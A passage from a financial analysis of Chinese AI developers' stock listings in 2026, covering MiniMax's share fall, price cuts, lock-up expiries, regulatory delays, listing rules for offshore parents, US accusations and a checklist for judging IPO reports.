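Part of the fall came from the wider market. The Hang Seng Tech Index was down 3.65 per cent on the morning of 22 October, according to JRJ's *MiniMax跌破发行价，跌幅一度达7.33%* (2026). But AI developers had also been cutting their prices. In late August Zhipu released a smaller model at a tenth of its flagship's price. OpenAI halved its API prices in September, and on 19 October MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, which it said cut the overall cost of agent tasks by 70 per cent. The new model didn't impress investors, according to Ifeng's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026).

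Commentators disagreed about how long the damage would last. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) blames the Chinese market and argues that better models won't soon close the revenue gap with American developers. It says many Chinese customers are manufacturers and wholesalers that can't or won't pay much for AI, while American developers sell to richer software and financial companies. It cites estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that seven leading Chinese developers had combined annualised revenue of about $10.7 billion between March and August, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

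Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) points to MiniMax's long gap without releasing a highly capable model, which is easier to fix. Events in December fit this explanation better. MiniMax shares gained about 39 per cent over two days while the Hong Kong market fell. Ma (2026), in *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*, recorded the first day's gain. National Business Daily's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%* (2026) reported that the second day's rise followed the release of M4, a large open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The two-day gain does not show whether Chinese customers will pay enough to make the business profitable.

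Shares in companies that supply data centres also fell. Securities Times' *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) includes Kinwong, the circuit-board maker that applied to list around 1 July, among recent Hong Kong listings that lost more than 10 per cent on 22 October. Kinwong must therefore have begun trading in Hong Kong within four months of applying.

The next day, subscriptions closed for shares in DSBJ, the world's third-largest maker of circuit boards. Individuals had applied for only 39 per cent of the shares set aside for them, Yicai reported. But 20 cornerstone investors, institutions that commit to buying before the offering opens, had taken about half the shares on sale. Weak retail demand doesn't necessarily stop a listing if institutions have already committed to buying enough shares.

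On 4 December, as MiniMax rose, Innolight fell by more than 8 per cent and the optical-fibre maker YOFC by more than 12 per cent. A report that "AI shares" are rising may therefore mean little for a company waiting to list. Such a company needs investors to like similar businesses that are already listed, such as Zhipu and MiniMax for a new model developer or Innolight for an optical supplier.

### What lower prices mean for companies still waiting

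A company with every approval may still postpone its listing if prices fall. Jiangsu Slender West Lake Culture and Tourism delayed its offering on 21 October, two days before it was due to list, citing market conditions among other reasons. It said it still intended to list.

Moonshot has a harder problem because its last private round valued it at $50 billion, about 50 times its annualised revenue for August. At the closing prices of 22 October, Zhipu was worth roughly 17 times its annualised revenue for August and MiniMax about nine times. Moonshot would be worth $17 billion at Zhipu's multiple and $9 billion at MiniMax's. These comparisons are rough, and Moonshot may have grown faster since August, but its newest investors would lose money if the public market valued it in the same way, so they may prefer to wait.

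Some companies kept planning to list despite the fall in prices. In November Alibaba was planning a separate Hong Kong listing for its chip unit, T-Head, according to The Standard. Ronald Wan of Partners Capital International told Yicai in October that Hong Kong listings could still raise HK$480 billion to HK$500 billion in 2026, although some planned offerings had been delayed or lapsed. EY forecasts a lower total, but it would still be the highest in five years, with technology companies raising more than any other industry.

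These totals support the view that listings would continue, but they are much weaker evidence of the terms, because most of the money came in before prices fell in October. A company that lists in a weak market may have to sell shares at a lower price, raise less money or rely on a few large investors.

### Expiring lock-ups

When a lock-up ends, many more shares can suddenly come onto the market. EY (2026) calculated that Hong Kong lock-ups covering more than HK$1 trillion of shares were due to end in 2026, over half of them in July, September and December. Information technology companies accounted for 32 per cent.

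Manycore, a design-software company that listed in April at HK$7.62 a share, was among the worst affected. On 19 October a lock-up ended on almost 1.6 billion shares, or 92.64 per cent of the company. The next day its managers promised not to sell their shares for 12 months, but the price kept falling and by 22 October was down more than 50 per cent for the month, Securities Times reported. Manycore's revenue had grown by only 1.5 per cent in the first half, which gave shareholders another reason to sell.

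Huxiu's *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026) estimated that 46 per cent of MiniMax's shares would be free to trade after a lock-up ended in July, and 65 per cent after another ended in October. Zhipu's figure would stay below 10 per cent after July. The largest Zhipu shareholder whose shares were being unlocked had state backing and seemed unlikely to sell quickly.

MiniMax's shares fell by 24.7 per cent in the week its July lock-up ended, according to Renaissance Capital's digest of 12 July, and the end of the lock-up can explain that fall. But between late August and 22 October the two companies' shares fell by nearly the same percentage, even though far more of MiniMax's could be sold. The price war and the weak market therefore explain the autumn fall better than lock-ups do.

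Most of Zhipu's shares could become free to trade on 8 January 2027, a year after it listed, if its early investors are under the 12-month restriction that applies to mainland companies in Hong Kong. Moonshot hopes to list in the same quarter and might have to compete for buyers with Zhipu investors selling their shares.

### Regulators

The CSRC rarely explains why a clearance is taking so long, so outsiders usually know only that the hearing hasn't happened. Problems at the exchange are easier to spot. In July the Hong Kong exchange returned an application from Inner Mongolia Xingye Silver & Tin Mining, even though CICC, a leading Chinese investment bank, was the sponsor. Chan (2026) reported in *Hong Kong exchange returns IPO application sponsored by CICC* that the company planned to reapply before the end of September. CICC is also one of Moonshot's banks, but a well-known sponsor doesn't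 guarantee that the exchange will accept an application.

Regulators can cause a delay even later, though this is unusual. DKE, which makes display modules for electronic paper, put off its first day of trading in July, saying it needed more time to finish an announcement and get regulators' clearances (Qi, 2026, *Hong Kong IPO debut delayed in rare move over missing regulatory data*).

Hong Kong's authorities have also become stricter about accounts and share orders. In July the city's audit regulator promised more inspections of newly listed companies, according to *As IPOs surge, Hong Kong’s audit regulator vows tougher scrutiny* (Qi, 2026). In the autumn the Securities and Futures Commission froze more than HK$4.6 billion in assets of two groups it suspected of creating false demand for three IPOs. If the suspicions are right, some reports of heavy oversubscription were misleading.

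### MiniMax's foreign parent

Having an offshore parent can make it much harder for a company to list than for others on the same exchange. Huxiu wrote in June that because MiniMax had a Cayman parent, it could list in Shanghai only if it had a market value of at least 200 billion yuan, or at least 20 billion yuan and official recognition that its own technology leads internationally. Its market value was then about 150 billion yuan.

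By the close on 22 October its value had fallen to HK$56.6 billion, or about 49 billion yuan. To pass the first test, its shares would have had to more than quadruple, to about HK$660. The company could still meet the financial part of the second test, but passing would also depend on the authorities' judgment of its technology. A lower share price makes a Shanghai listing less likely, which gives investors one less reason to buy the shares.

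Huxiu also reported that MiniMax had registered for tutoring. If so, in June it was already preparing for a Shanghai listing, which the press reports of late May alone would not establish. Zhipu is a mainland company, so it doesn't face MiniMax's value tests. Huxiu reported that it reached the acceptance stage 11 days after registering for tutoring. Its existing Hong Kong listing may have helped, but the authorities can evidently move much faster than the usual three months.

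### US pressure

On 8 September 2026 a US advisory accused six Chinese AI companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. An accusation like this can discourage foreign investors and prompt more questions from reviewers, particularly in Shanghai, where a model developer must explain how it obtains its data. It could also threaten business with American companies, such as Moonshot's proposed cloud deals. It can't directly block a listing, because listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai don't need American permission.

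Zhipu sold all the shares it offered in its January IPO despite being on a US trade blacklist, which suggests that US pressure alone needn't stop a listing. But a company that can't buy enough advanced chips may eventually become less attractive to investors.

Moonshot also faced US accusations, and its expected listing date slipped. It is harder to tell whether the accusations contributed, because the normal review and the company's unfinished restructuring are enough to explain the delay. Moonshot also completed its last private funding round in October, so the accusations hadn't driven away all its investors.

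### A checklist for new reports

1. **Find the actual step.** Only a formal application means that the company has filed.
2. **Look for a record.** A notice from the exchange, the CSRC or a listed parent is better evidence than an anonymous report, however many outlets repeat it.
3. **Ask who benefits.** Be more sceptical if the company is raising private money at the time.
4. **Count forward from the last confirmed date.** In Hong Kong, allow at least five months after filing, and often longer for CSRC clearance. In Shanghai, allow about five months after formal acceptance, as Unitree needed.
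5. **Check the parent company.** Replacing a foreign one can add six to 12 months.
6. **Check the money.** See whether a figure is the sum to be raised or the value of the whole company, and whether it is in yuan, Hong Kong dollars or US dollars. Then compare the valuation with current prices for similar listed companies.
7. **Check the calendar.** Large offerings and expiring lock-ups in the same weeks make a delay or a lower price more likely.
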